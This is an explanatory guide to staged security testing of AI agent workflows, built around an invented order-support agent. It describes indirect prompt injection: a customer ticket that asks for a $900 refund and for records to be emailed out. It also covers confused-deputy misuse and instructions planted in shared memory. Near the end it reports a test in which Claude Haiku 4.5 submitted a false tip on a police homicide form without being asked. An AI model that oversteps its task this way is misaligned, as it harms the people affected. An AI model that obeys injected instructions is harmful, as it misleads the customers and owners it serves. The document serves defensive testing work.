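# Staged security assessment of a single AI agent workflow, with retesting before the scope expands

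## What is a staged assessment of one agent workflow?

A staged security assessment of an AI agent is a security test that begins with one bounded job and can later widen to more of the system. The testers may be the system owner's staff or an outside firm. With written permission, they check what the agent can reach, attack it under controlled conditions and report what they find. The owner's engineers fix the weaknesses, and the testers attack again to see whether the fixes work. The owner then decides whether to widen the test.

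An agent here is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as a database query, a payment interface or email. An agent with a payment tool can issue a refund itself, whereas a chatbot can only draft the refund letter for a person to act on. A workflow is one bounded job that an agent does. Its owner describes it by naming the trigger, the inputs, the tools and data the agent uses, the identities it acts under and the permitted outcomes.

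### An invented example: the order-support agent

The example throughout is an invented company that runs an order-support agent. Each customer ticket starts a workflow in which the agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, issues a refund if one is due and sends a reply. Company policy caps refunds at $200, but the agent acts through a service account (a login that belongs to a program rather than a person) that can read every customer's record, refund any amount and email any address. The company has three other agent workflows, for supplier invoices, staff questions and code maintenance.

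The gap between what the policy allows and what the account can do matters because strangers write the tickets. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to redirect its actions. Suppose a customer of the invented company complains about a late parcel and adds that a manager has approved a $900 refund and wants the order history sent to an outside address. The software passes this text to the language model along with the company's own instructions. If the model treats the customer's text as instructions from the company, it calls the refund tool with $900. The service account has no cap, so the payment goes through, and the email tool sends the records out, all without a stolen password. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also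 calls this "agent hijacking" and counts data theft and the running of malicious code among the possible results.

### Penetration tests, red-team exercises and benchmarks

The attack part of the assessment is a penetration test, in which testers imitate real attackers to find ways around a system's security features. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) gives a similar definition.

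A red-team exercise has a wider target. NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* as a simulation of an adversary's attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, so it tests the organisation's own defences as well as its software. At the invented company, a red team might trick a support manager out of a password, use the manager's account to reach the order-support agent, and see whether anyone in the security department notices the refunds. Testers whose engagement (the agreed piece of assessment work) covers only the order-support workflow would not target the manager.

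A proposal's scope is a safer guide than its label to which of these a buyer will get. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the loose use of "AI red-teaming" and reports that some experts consider prompt hacking closer to stress testing than to red-teaming in the older, cyber-security sense. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) uses the same term for tests of isolated model behaviour, full agent workflows and dependencies between agents.

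A benchmark, by contrast, runs a standard set of tasks and attacks against a model so that researchers can compare models. One example is NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a codebase for research into agent hijacking that the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) adapted from an ETH Zurich project. Large competitions yield similar comparisons. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people aimed more than 272,000 attacks at 13 leading models, and no model withstood all of them.

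That result is a good reason not to rely on the choice of model for protection. But it can't show what a successful attack would cost a particular company, because the test didn't include that company's own accounts, tools and data. If the invented company put a hard $200 limit on the service account, the model's benchmark score wouldn't change, but the largest single refund a hijacked agent could issue would drop from unlimited to $200.

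### The seven steps

The assessment runs through seven steps, and each leaves a document behind.

| Step | What happens | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the workflow | The owner describes one job: trigger, inputs, tools, data, identities, permitted outcomes | Workflow description |
| 2. Authorise | The owner and the testers agree on scope, methods, dates, contacts and stop conditions | Signed authorisation with rules of engagement |
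| 3. Review permissions | Testers compare the access the agent holds with the access the workflow needs | Permission table |
| 4. Attack | Testers try to bring about harmful outcomes under controlled conditions, then rank what they found | Test log and findings report |
| 5. Fix | Engineers change permissions, code or design | Record of the change made for each finding |
| 6. Retest | Testers repeat the successful attacks and try close variants | Retest report |
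| 7. Decide on expansion | The owner widens the scope, holds it or reduces it | Expansion decision, with reasons |

Each later step depends on documents from the earlier ones. The authorisation takes its scope (the systems, accounts, data, actions and dates it covers) from the workflow description. Testers pick targets from the permission table. In the invented example, the refunds row is an obvious place to begin, because the agent needs to refund up to $200 but its permission has no limit. A finding, which is a documented weakness, has to include a way to reproduce it so that it can be retested properly. The owner should have a retest report, and not only the engineers' word that the problem is fixed, before deciding whether to expand the scope.

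In a staged assessment, testers review permissions before attacking the model, because a team that tests only prompts can miss the easiest way in. *AI Security*, the German testing firm SRLabs' account of its own practice, describes one example. The firm examined an enterprise AI assistant that anyone on the internet could reach and found that its operators had left a debugging mode on in production. That opened a path to administrative credentials and then to the identity tokens the assistant held, and the firm never touched the model. SRLabs presents this as a single case, not a measure of how common such paths are.

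### Where the sequence comes from

No single standard defines the whole sequence. Its basic structure comes from conventional penetration testing, which Scarfone and colleagues divided into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, though they noted that other groupings are equally acceptable. The permission review comes from ordinary access management, where administrators have long compared what an account can do with what its holder needs. The decision whether to expand the scope draws more on advice about deploying agents gradually, such as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. That publication describes the relevant standards as immature.

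Newer methods written for agents include some of the same steps. The reference page *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)* lists four phases in the Alliance's guide: preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. Commercial practice comes somewhat closer to the full sequence. According to Appsecco's *AI agent security testing*, the firm agrees in writing which workflows, tools, data sources and approval gates it will and will not test, prefers a sandbox with test accounts, and offers to retest after fixes. This seller's description of its own service is decent evidence that customers can buy this kind of engagement, but it doesn't show how well one works.

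So the seven steps sensibly combine existing parts. An organisation that wants to claim conformity with a recognised standard will have to name the standard and the step it applies to.

### What agents change

A tester who exploits an ordinary software flaw can usually do it again if the system hasn't changed, though some attacks depend on split-second timing. Agents are less consistent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that the same prompt can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text and changes in the environment.

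Repeating an attack therefore matters a good deal. When the US AI Safety Institute repeated its hijacking attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Those figures date from early 2025 and belong to older models, but the arithmetic still applies. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty independent tries, so one failed attempt on the invented order-support agent would show very little.

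SC Media, a security trade publication, goes further, and seemingly too far, when it calls reproducible exploits impossible under standard methods if the target is an AI model. Testers can reproduce the rate at which an exploit succeeds. If one tester reports that a certain ticket produced an unauthorised refund in 6 of 20 attempts, a colleague can run the ticket another 20 times and see whether the rate is similar. The break-in that SRLabs described involved no model output, so it didn't depend on chance variation in a model's responses.

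Attackers can also manipulate the agent through ordinary language. In SQL injection, an older, related attack, someone types database commands into a form field and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by keeping commands and data in separate channels. A language model, however, receives the company's instructions and the customer's ticket as one body of text, and SC Media traces prompt injection to the model's failure to tell the two apart. Developers train models to prioritize the company's instructions, which helps, but the competition results above suggest that no developer has yet made this reliable. The invented company also can't block customers' messages, because the agent's job is to read them.

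The agent also has delegated authority. Customers of the invented company can't access the refund tool, but the agent can, so a customer who can steer the agent can use its access. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy": someone with few privileges manipulates a trusted program into using its greater ones. Checking the agent's login doesn't prevent this, because the login is genuine. OpenAI advises enterprise security teams that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there, and that they must also verify on whose behalf it is acting.

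The danger grows when an agent combines several tools. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk, but the combination permits actions that nobody approved as a whole. SRLabs reduces the problem to three ingredients: access to private data, untrusted content that reaches the model, and a way to send data out. The invented order-support agent has all three. Reading customer records and sending email are both normal for a support tool, but together they could let an attacker use a malicious ticket to extract other people's data. This is a reason to test the whole workflow as well as each tool.

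### Staging the assessment and staging the deployment

A staged assessment is easy to confuse with a staged deployment. In a staged assessment, the testers' access grows. At the invented company, they might begin with order support and move on to supplier invoices. In a staged deployment, the agent's own access grows, as when an agent that could only propose refunds gains the power to issue them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a scoping matrix to grade deployed agents along these lines. At one level an authorised person must approve every change, and at the next the agent can act without further approval once a person has started it. The grade describes what an agent may do, not whether anyone has attacked it at that level.

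The testers' access can grow without the agents gaining any. For example, all four workflows at the invented company might have been running for a year before anyone tests them. The testers could then test them one at a time without any agent gaining a permission, and the fixes would probably remove some existing ones.

A deployment can also move on a stage, often without anyone quite deciding that it should. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. When the job later expands from finding problems to fixing them, the team grants wider write access than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Any earlier test was of an agent with less access than the one now in service.

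An owner can also coordinate changes to what the testers may touch and what the agent may do. For example, the invented company might want its order-support agent to change delivery addresses. It could first connect the new tool in a sandbox, let the testers attack it there with made-up customers, and give it to the live agent only after a successful retest. The owner still has to record a separate decision for each change, because approving the test does not approve the agent's use of the tool.

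## Why start with one workflow?

A security assessment adds some risk of its own. To test the order-support agent, the invented company has to create accounts for the testers, connect their software to its systems and let them try to make the agent misbehave. Anyone who steals the testers' passwords gets their access, and a test attack that works better than expected can send real money to the wrong person. The main argument for starting with one workflow is that a theft or mistake in the first weeks can then reach the systems of one workflow instead of four.

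### What counts as exposure

Exposure covers which systems and data the testers, their tooling or a hijacked agent could reach during the assessment, what they could do with them, and how long the access lasts. An account that can read ten made-up orders for an afternoon adds almost no exposure, but control of the order-support agent's service account, which can issue uncapped refunds, is serious even for that long.

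The testers' logins are only part of this. An assessment also produces tools, copies of data and written instructions for breaking in.

| Source of exposure | At the invented company | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' credentials | Logins to the agent's settings and logs | When administrators revoke them and the old logins fail |
| The agent under attack | Refunds, customer records, email to any address | When the attacks stop and engineers clear any planted instructions |
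| Test tooling | Attack scripts and access tokens on a tester's laptop | When the testers remove the tools and administrators cancel the tokens |
| Evidence | Screenshots and logs that contain customers' details | When the testers delete every copy |
| The report | Steps for obtaining an unauthorised refund | When a retest shows that the steps no longer work |

In 2020, attackers stole the tools that FireEye, an American security company, used to imitate intruders in security tests. FireEye (2020) released hundreds of countermeasures because it didn't know whether the thieves meant to use the tools or publish them. In its alert *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that others could use the tools to take control of systems, though it had no reports of this at the time.

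A more recent case involved Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for security problems. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), from Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, describes how an attacker published altered versions of the program in March 2026. In automated software pipelines, the altered code collected passwords and cloud keys and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The European Commission was among the victims. According to CERT-EU, the cyber-security service for EU institutions, the attacker obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts, and that key gave control over other accounts. The theft may affect data from at least 29 other EU bodies.

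Testers can also leave behind a way into a system. CISA's red team broke into a US critical infrastructure organisation, at its request, through a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets someone run commands remotely. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* traces the shell to earlier security testing by a third party, and the organisation's defenders hadn't known it was there. SiliconANGLE's *Pentera Labs warns vulnerable demo apps are being actively exploited* (2026) similarly reports a security vendor's finding that companies left deliberately insecure practice applications running in their production clouds, and that attackers used them to take over cloud accounts.

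Evidence and reports from security tests are attractive to thieves. McGrew (2016), in *Secure Penetration Testing Operations*, found that many common testing tools did not protect client data in transit or in storage by default. Those tools may have improved since, but a buyer can still ask a testing firm how it stores what it collects. BeyondMachines' *BePrime Cybersecurity Breach Exposes Client Pentest Reports and Network Infrastructure* describes an alleged theft from a Mexican security provider, including clients' penetration-test reports and unencrypted passwords. The provider confirmed a security incident but did not confirm that these items were taken.

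Staging the assessment makes a stolen report less useful to an attacker. After a broad test, the invented company would have one document describing open weaknesses in all four workflows. If it tests, fixes and retests one workflow at a time, a stolen report would mostly describe weaknesses that engineers had already fixed.

### Counting workflow-weeks

The invented company could test all four workflows together for six weeks, which would give the testers 24 workflow-weeks of access (4 × 6).

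It could instead run four three-week stages, one for each workflow. This takes twelve weeks rather than six, because each stage has its own set-up and retest. If administrators revoke the testers' access after each stage, that access totals 12 workflow-weeks (4 × 3). If nobody revokes it, the testers gain access to one more workflow at each stage, and the total is 30 workflow-weeks (3 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)).

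| Plan | After 3 weeks | After 6 weeks | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 12 | 24 | 24 (week 6) |
| Staged, access revoked | 3 | 6 | 12 (week 12) |
| Staged, access accumulates | 3 | 9 | 30 (week 12) |

Both staged plans have much lower exposure early on. A password stolen in week two would give access to one workflow instead of four. The company also knows least about its agents and testers in the early weeks, so a surprise is probably most likely then. But the plan without revocation passes the broad test's total exposure midway through week 11, and by then the testers can reach everything.

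In general, with *n* workflows, a broad test of *T* weeks comes to *nT* workflow-weeks. Stages of *s* weeks each, with access revoked after each stage, come to *ns*, which is lower whenever a stage is shorter than the broad test. Without revocation, the total is *sn*(*n* + 1)/2, which is lower only if each stage is shorter than 2*T*/(*n* + 1) weeks. That limit is 2.4 weeks for the invented company. With nine workflows and the same six-week broad test, it is 1.2 weeks, which leaves little time for fixes and retesting. So in practice staging lowers the total only if someone revokes the access.

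A workflow-week is a crude unit, because a week with the agent that answers staff questions is less dangerous than a week with one that can issue unlimited refunds. The company could give the riskier workflows more weight. It could also reduce the testers' authority. Three weeks in a sandbox with made-up customers may well be less dangerous than one day on the live system. The count leaves out evidence, which stays exposed for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

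Revocation is easy to get wrong. Aqua Security's engineers replaced Trivy's credentials on 1 March 2026, after an earlier break-in, but they missed some. The attacker used the remaining ones to publish the altered scanner on 19 March, and regained access after the company had contained that attack. At the end of a stage, the invented company should try the old logins and tokens to confirm that they fail. Having them expire automatically on the stage's last day would be better still, because access would end even if everyone forgot about them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise limiting an agent's access to the exact resources, operations and times that a job needs.

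### Finding shared flaws before opening the next workflow

A company that builds several agents tends to build them in similar ways, and so may repeat its mistakes. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests by the chip company's AI red team. When an agent proved exploitable, the team usually found the same few problems, whichever software framework the developers had used:

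- People who had no need for the agent could use it.
- Its tools let an attacker run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and keys in plain text.

NVIDIA doesn't give counts, and people reached most of the agents through chat. Still, a company with four agents built by the same engineers has good reason to expect some overlap.

Suppose the invented company's four agents share one email tool that accepts any address. In the first stage, the testers discover this flaw when a malicious ticket makes the agent email a customer's order history to a stranger. The engineers then restrict the tool to approved addresses in all four workflows before the testers begin the supplier-invoice stage. A broad test would have found the same flaw, perhaps just as quickly, but the testers would have had access to the other three workflows before it was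 fixed and might have documented it four times.

This only works if the engineers apply the fix to all the workflows at once. If they repair order support and leave the others for later stages, three live workflows will still have a known vulnerability, and the report will explain how to exploit it.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on agent security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, proposes a cycle in which each stage has to produce the evidence that justifies starting the next. Under this rule, the invented company would not allow access to supplier invoices until it had finished the order-support retest.

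### The evidence for staging

No published study appears to compare staged with broad security assessments. In the closest experiment, Scandariato, Walden and Joosen had nine participants examine two open-source blogging applications. They compared automated code analysis with penetration testing done without inside knowledge, but did not compare narrow and broad scopes.

A direct comparison seems feasible. Researchers could plant the same flaws in identical copies of a small company's systems, then give one group of testers access to everything at once and another group access to one workflow at a time. They would record which flaws each group found and what access it held. Until someone does this, the case for staging rests on reasoning and analogy.

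Most of the analogies for starting with one workflow come from deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends six steps: replaying known failures, simulation, attacks in a sandbox, a trial in which the agent can read but not act, a small live release, and continuous monitoring. Nobody has tested either recommendation against an alternative, and both are about increasing what the agent may do. They support learning from a small failure before risking a large one, but they can't show that testers who begin with one workflow find as many serious flaws as testers who begin with four.

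### When the boundary exists only on paper

The arithmetic above depends on the workflows being separate. Suppose all four of the invented company's agents log in through the same service account. The authorisation covers only order support, but a hijacked order-support agent could also pay supplier invoices and alter code. Every week of testing then exposes all four workflows, so the twelve-week staged plan comes to 48 workflow-weeks, twice the total for the broad test. Revoking access between stages doesn't help, because each new stage exposes all four again.

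Shared secrets have much the same effect. In the CISA exercise that began with the leftover web shell, the red team gained full control of one web server and could then read a file store holding the home directories of hundreds of users. It collected 61 private keys there, including keys for two accounts with full control of hundreds of servers. About two weeks after getting in, it controlled one of the machines that manage logins for the organisation's Windows computers. A boundary drawn around the first web server would have left out much of what an attacker could reach from it.

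The link may also run through another company. Check Point's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) summarises an incident in which an attacker got into Vercel, a cloud platform, through a connected app, using access tokens stolen from another company, Context.ai. Vercel's list of systems might not have included Context.ai.

Networks and memory can also connect workflows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer-support tickets. An attacker compromises a scheduling component the agent uses, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because the network doesn't separate the agents properly. Memory is a less obvious connection. If the invented company's agents share a store of notes, a tester's malicious ticket could leave an instruction there that the supplier-invoice agent reads a week later, when nobody is watching for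 it.

Separation does sometimes contain an attack. In CISA's SILENTSHIELD exercise, its red team took over one section of a federal agency's network through an unpatched web server (CISA, 2024). ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* explains that the team couldn't get from there into the Windows section because it lacked the credentials. The agency's defences were poor in other respects and the team was also running a phishing campaign, so the missing credentials blocked only one route. Aqua Security says that the Trivy attack never reached its commercial products, which shared no code repositories, secrets or build systems with the open-source project. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the attack path the company describes.

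So the owner should check for shared accounts, memory, networks and secrets before relying on a narrow scope. This check can also create exposure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, notes that assessing agents' permissions may require access to particularly sensitive infrastructure. At the invented company, an administrator could export the account settings and give the testers a copy, so that they wouldn't need an administrator's login.

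If the check finds a shared account, the company can give order support its own account before testing begins. This is worth doing anyway, because a real attacker could use the shared account. If the change would take months, the testers could attack a separate copy of the workflow. If neither option is practical, the company should treat the assessment as a broad one, with the approvals and precautions that requires.

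### Objections to starting small

Some attacks pass through several workflows. A ticket might lead the order-support agent to write a false note about a supplier, which the invoice agent later reads and acts on. Each agent could pass its own test even if the two are unsafe together. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that examining components separately is not enough, because many risks come from how they interact.

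A single-workflow test can reduce this drawback but not remove it. Testers can record everything the order-support agent writes where another agent might read it, and can treat an attacker's control over that text as a finding even if it has caused no harm yet. Testing the full chain has to wait for a later stage that covers multiple workflows. Designers of security benchmarks face a similar trade-off. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, notes that covering more paths, including the spread of an attack from one agent to another, competes with limits on cost and time.

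Delay is a more serious problem if the agents are already in use. Testers would finish all four workflows by the end of week 6 under the broad plan, but wouldn't start on the fourth until week 10 under the staged plan. An outside attacker could exploit a flaw in that workflow in the meantime. The early results can also go out of date. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) warns that changes to an agent's model, tools or code can make an assessment obsolete soon after it ends.

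The company can address the worst problems sooner without subjecting every workflow to test attacks. In the first week, its own staff can review the permissions in all four workflows and remove those that no agent needs. They can also cap refunds or require a person to approve payments. An unfixed flaw in the fourth workflow would then do less harm before that workflow is assessed.

Organisations with live agents should usually assess the most dangerous workflows first, because outsiders can already reach them. For agents that aren't in use yet, it makes sense to begin with the least dangerous workflow. Pulse Security's *Timeboxed Penetration Testing* notes that NIST's testing guide tells organisations to choose systems by the impact a breach would have and by how long ago someone last assessed them. Order support is a sensible first choice on that basis, because strangers write its inputs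 and it can pay out money. Salesforce's training course *Identify and Manage AI Agent Risks* also tells readers to map one process first and lists customer support among its examples.

Four stages also mean four rounds of paperwork, accounts and briefings. Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie*, a 2020 report on penetration testing, assumes that an average engagement takes eight to ten days. If set-up takes two days each time, four rounds take eight days, about as long as an average engagement. The company can save some of this time by reusing the contract terms, sandbox and attack scripts, but not all of it, because each workflow has its own accounts and data. For a company with four small, low-risk agents, the repeated set-up could well cost more than the lower exposure is worth.

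The last objection is that real attackers respect no scope. In-house testers named limited scope as their biggest challenge in *Voice of an In-House Pentester* (2024), a survey by Sprocket Security, which sells testing. The CISA exercise illustrates the problem. Its red team started with no inside knowledge and sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people. When that failed, it searched the organisation's internet-facing machines until it found the web shell. Testers limited to one named application might never have looked at that server.

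If the order-support agent passes, the company has learned something about order support and almost nothing about the other three workflows. It would be a mistake to tell customers or directors that "our agents passed a security test". Attackers aren't limited to one workflow, so the testing should cover everything eventually, but that doesn't mean the testers need access to everything on the first day.

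### When to begin with a broad assessment

Sometimes the broad assessment should come first, most clearly when a break-in is suspected. If the invented company sees refunds that nobody can explain, it needs to know how far any intruder has got, and investigators limited to order support might not find out.

A company that doesn't know which agents it has also needs to look widely, because it can't choose a sensible first workflow from an incomplete list. Kroll's *Continuous Penetration Testing* describes a service that begins with a full manual test of all the client's internet-facing systems, uses that as a baseline, and then repeats smaller cycles of testing, fixing and retesting. This is the opposite order from staging. Kroll sells the service, but the reasoning is sound for a client that has lost track of what it runs. Much of the benefit may come from the inventory, which the client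 can often compile without a penetration test.

Broad testing also makes more sense when the workflows can't be separated. If four agents pass work to each other under one account, testing one would still expose the other three and would miss the handovers between them. Broad testing, in the form of a red-team exercise, also suits a company that wants to know whether its security staff would notice an intruder.

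Finally, the company may be able to copy all four workflows into an isolated sandbox with made-up data and accounts that don't work anywhere else. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats and defences, says that running unsafe tests against live systems is risky and that other people can't reproduce the results. A hijacked agent can reach little in a good sandbox, so the exposure argument for staging is much weaker there. The test tools and the report still need protection, and staging may help engineers fix shared flaws early. But if the copy is faithful and the isolation holds, the company could reasonably test all four workflows at once.

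## Who must authorise the tests, and how is their boundary enforced?

Before anyone attacks the order-support agent, the invented company needs permission from everyone whose systems the attack could affect. It also needs technical limits that keep the attack within those systems, because the agent may not follow a written boundary and the people who build the test environment may make mistakes.

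### Whose consent the owner needs

The workflow's owner has to authorise the tests, but it isn't always obvious who can do so on the owner's behalf. At the invented company, the head of customer support runs the order-support agent, but finance controls the payment account and IT controls the customer database, so the head of support can't authorise an attack on either of them. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that at least the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management sign. A senior manager with authority over all three departments would be the obvious choice here.

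Much of the workflow probably runs on other companies' systems. Scarfone and colleagues advised in 2008 that if part of a network belongs to a third party, that party usually has to consent in writing too. The same reasoning applies to a language model that an outside company hosts.

| Party | What the tests might touch | What the invented company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | The workflow, its accounts and its data | A signature from someone with authority over all of them |
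| Model provider | The model, usage limits and abuse checks | The current terms, and written permission if they restrict this kind of test |
| Cloud host | Servers and networks | The current testing policy, and approval for anything it excludes |
| Payment company | The refund interface | Access to its test mode, or written consent |
| Email service | Outgoing messages | A local test mailbox, or written consent |

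Cloud hosts often give their consent in a published policy. For some years, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have let customers test their own cloud resources without asking first, subject to rules such as a ban on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it stops working. That permission doesn't cover the host's underlying systems or other customers. Hosts revise these policies, so the owner should read the current version and keep a dated copy with the authorisation.

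Model providers' usage policies commonly restrict attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and a test can look like such an attempt even when it targets the invented company's own refund tool. A provider's automated checks might flag a run of malicious tickets and suspend the account, which would also stop customer support if the live agent uses the same account. The company should describe the planned tests to the provider, get a written answer, and run them through a separate account that the provider knows about.

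The owner can't authorise tests on other people's systems. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to verify, before they begin, that every public internet address they are given belongs to the organisation, since one wrong digit could direct an attack at somebody else. Customers also need protection because their tickets contain names, addresses and complaints. Privacy law may limit what the company can show to outside testers, but testing with made-up customer records avoids most of this problem.

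### Computer-misuse law in the US and the UK

What follows is general information, not legal advice.

The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they merely use permitted access for a bad purpose. A written scope therefore has direct legal weight. If it covers the order database but not the supplier invoices, a tester who reads the invoices may lose the protection of the authorisation.

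In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

The UK equivalent is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to do something with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution doesn't have to prove damage. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control it and no consent from someone who does, which is another reason the head of support's signature isn't enough. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about impairing one. Campaigners have pressed for a defence for good-faith researchers, so a company should check whether Parliament has amended the Act.

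Legislators wrote both laws with human intruders in mind. If an agent wanders out of scope by itself, the testers may lack the intention or knowledge that these offences require, but the organisation it damaged could still sue. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in every penetration test. Lawyers can write a contract that settles whether the owner or the testing firm pays for an accident, though it won't bind a third party whose system the agent broke into.

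### The rules of engagement

NIST (Scarfone et al., 2008) defines rules of engagement as detailed guidelines and constraints on how testers carry out a security test, set before it starts. They also give named people permission to break into company systems, which company policy normally forbids. The NIST guide includes a template, and GovRAMP, a US programme that checks the security of cloud services for state and local governments, has a newer one that doubles as a test plan. The NIST template needs some additions for an agent, which has instructions, memory and a model supplier as well as servers.

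The rules should list the assets that testers may attack and those they may not. Scarfone and colleagues call the second list crucial and give a payroll database as an example entry. Testers will still find systems on neither list, because an agent can have connections its owner has forgotten. The safest rule is that anything unlisted is out of scope until the owner adds it in writing.

The rules should define permitted and prohibited methods similarly precisely. A limit such as "no more than ten tickets a minute" is harder to dispute than "no disruptive testing". For an agent, the rules should specify which inputs testers may write (tickets, order notes, attachments) and whether they may approach staff. They should also specify whether testers may use their own AI tools, and where those tools send the company's data.

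The dates should include daily hours and a time zone. Testing shouldn't overlap with an upgrade, because then nobody could tell which version failed. Scarfone and colleagues suggest testing some live systems in the evening, to avoid the busiest periods.

Each tester needs a separate test identity so that administrators can trace every action to a person and close the account afterwards. The made-up customers need recognisable names too. Scarfone and colleagues also advise recording the addresses of the testers' machines, and they allow security staff to turn off alerts for those addresses. For most agent tests, labelling the alerts seems better than silencing them, because with the alerts silenced, staff could also miss an attacker who had taken over a tester's laptop.

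The contacts include someone who can switch the agent off and someone at the testing firm who is reachable whenever tests are running. Each contact should have a deputy and a telephone number. Testers at the invented company shouldn't report an emergency through the support inbox, because the agent under attack reads it.

Stop conditions should include the appearance of a real customer's record, a connection to an unapproved address, and any sign of a genuine intruder. If there may be an intruder, Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers leave the affected systems alone while the organisation responds. Anyone should be able to stop the test, but only a named person should restart it.

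The rules on evidence cover what testers record and how they protect it. The minimum log in the 2008 guide records the time, the tester, the source and target machines, the tool and the command. For an agent, testers should add the model version, its instructions, the full text of the attack and every tool call that followed. They need little private data to prove a leak. If a malicious ticket makes the agent email out one made-up order history, a hundred more would add little evidence. Testers should report a serious finding without waiting for the final report, because the owner may need to fix the live agent that day.

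Clean-up covers accounts, files, made-up orders and any instructions the testers planted in the agent's memory. Ordinary deletion can leave recoverable data on a disk, so Scarfone and colleagues describe stronger methods, from overwriting to physical destruction. They note that some organisations bar outside testers from accessing any test data after the final report. That could make a retest difficult. The invented company could itself keep the steps for reproducing each finding and return them to the testers when the fixes are ready.

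Once testing begins, testers who want to depart from the rules normally need written permission from the person who signed the rules. A chat message from an engineer shouldn't count as permission.

### A scope statement for the order-support agent

The invented company's statement might read as follows.

In this invented example, a company authorises three named testers to attack its order-support workflow in a sandbox from 09:00 on 11 January to 17:00 on 29 January 2027, local time. They may attack the sandbox copies of the agent's instructions and memory, ticket inbox, order database, refund tool and email tool, where all customers and orders are made up. Everything else is out of scope, including all live systems; the supplier-invoice, staff-question and code-maintenance workflows; real customers and staff; and the internal systems of the model provider, cloud host, payment company and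 email service. The testers may submit tickets and order notes containing malicious instructions, at up to ten a minute, but may not try to overload any service. If they see a real person's data, a real payment or a connection to an unapproved address, they must stop and telephone the security contact, and only the head of security may restart the tests. The test accounts expire when the authorised period ends, and the testers must delete their copies of the evidence within 14 days and confirm this in writing.

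The details come from the workflow description. The statement covers only this stage, so giving the testers access to supplier invoices would require a new authorisation.

### Four places to run the tests

The invented company can run the same malicious ticket in four environments, each closer to its real operations.

| Environment | What is real | What the ticket can reveal | Worst likely result |
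|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | The model and its instructions | Whether the agent tries to issue a $900 refund | A false entry in a test log |
| Sandbox with synthetic records | Also the tools' software | Whether the refund tool accepts the request | Damage to made-up records |
| Production-like copy | Also the live settings and permissions | Whether a mistake in the live configuration lets the refund through | An action on a live system, if engineers copied a working password |
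| Live system | Everything | Whether the attack works in service | A real payment or data leak |

A simulated refund tool is a small program that records the agent's request and returns a success message. It is cheap and safe, so testers can run hundreds of attempts. But it accepts every request, while the real payment system might refuse a refund larger than the original order. Testers can check this in the sandbox, which runs the actual software with made-up customers and the payment company's test mode.

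Sandboxes tend to differ from live systems, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that testers can miss vulnerabilities as a result. For instance, SRLabs found a debugging mode turned on in an enterprise assistant in production, and a freshly built sandbox might not have had it. A production-like copy reduces this problem by using the live settings, but engineers can easily copy live passwords and addresses along with them. They should replace all of these before testing starts.

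Live testing needs separate approval and may be unnecessary. If sandbox tests have shown that the agent will request a $900 refund and that the refund tool will pay it, an administrator can instead check whether the live account has the same permission. If doubt remains, the company could allow 20 live refunds of up to $5 each, paid to cards it owns. Its direct loss would then be at most $100, provided the payment system enforces both limits.

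Even harmless-looking tasks can cause trouble on live systems. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a test in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told Claude Haiku 4.5 to perform example tasks on random web pages. The model found a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip through its form, though nobody had asked it to attack anything. Anthropic has since dropped some of its tests on public websites, moved others offline and rebuilt the rest so they don't reach live sites.

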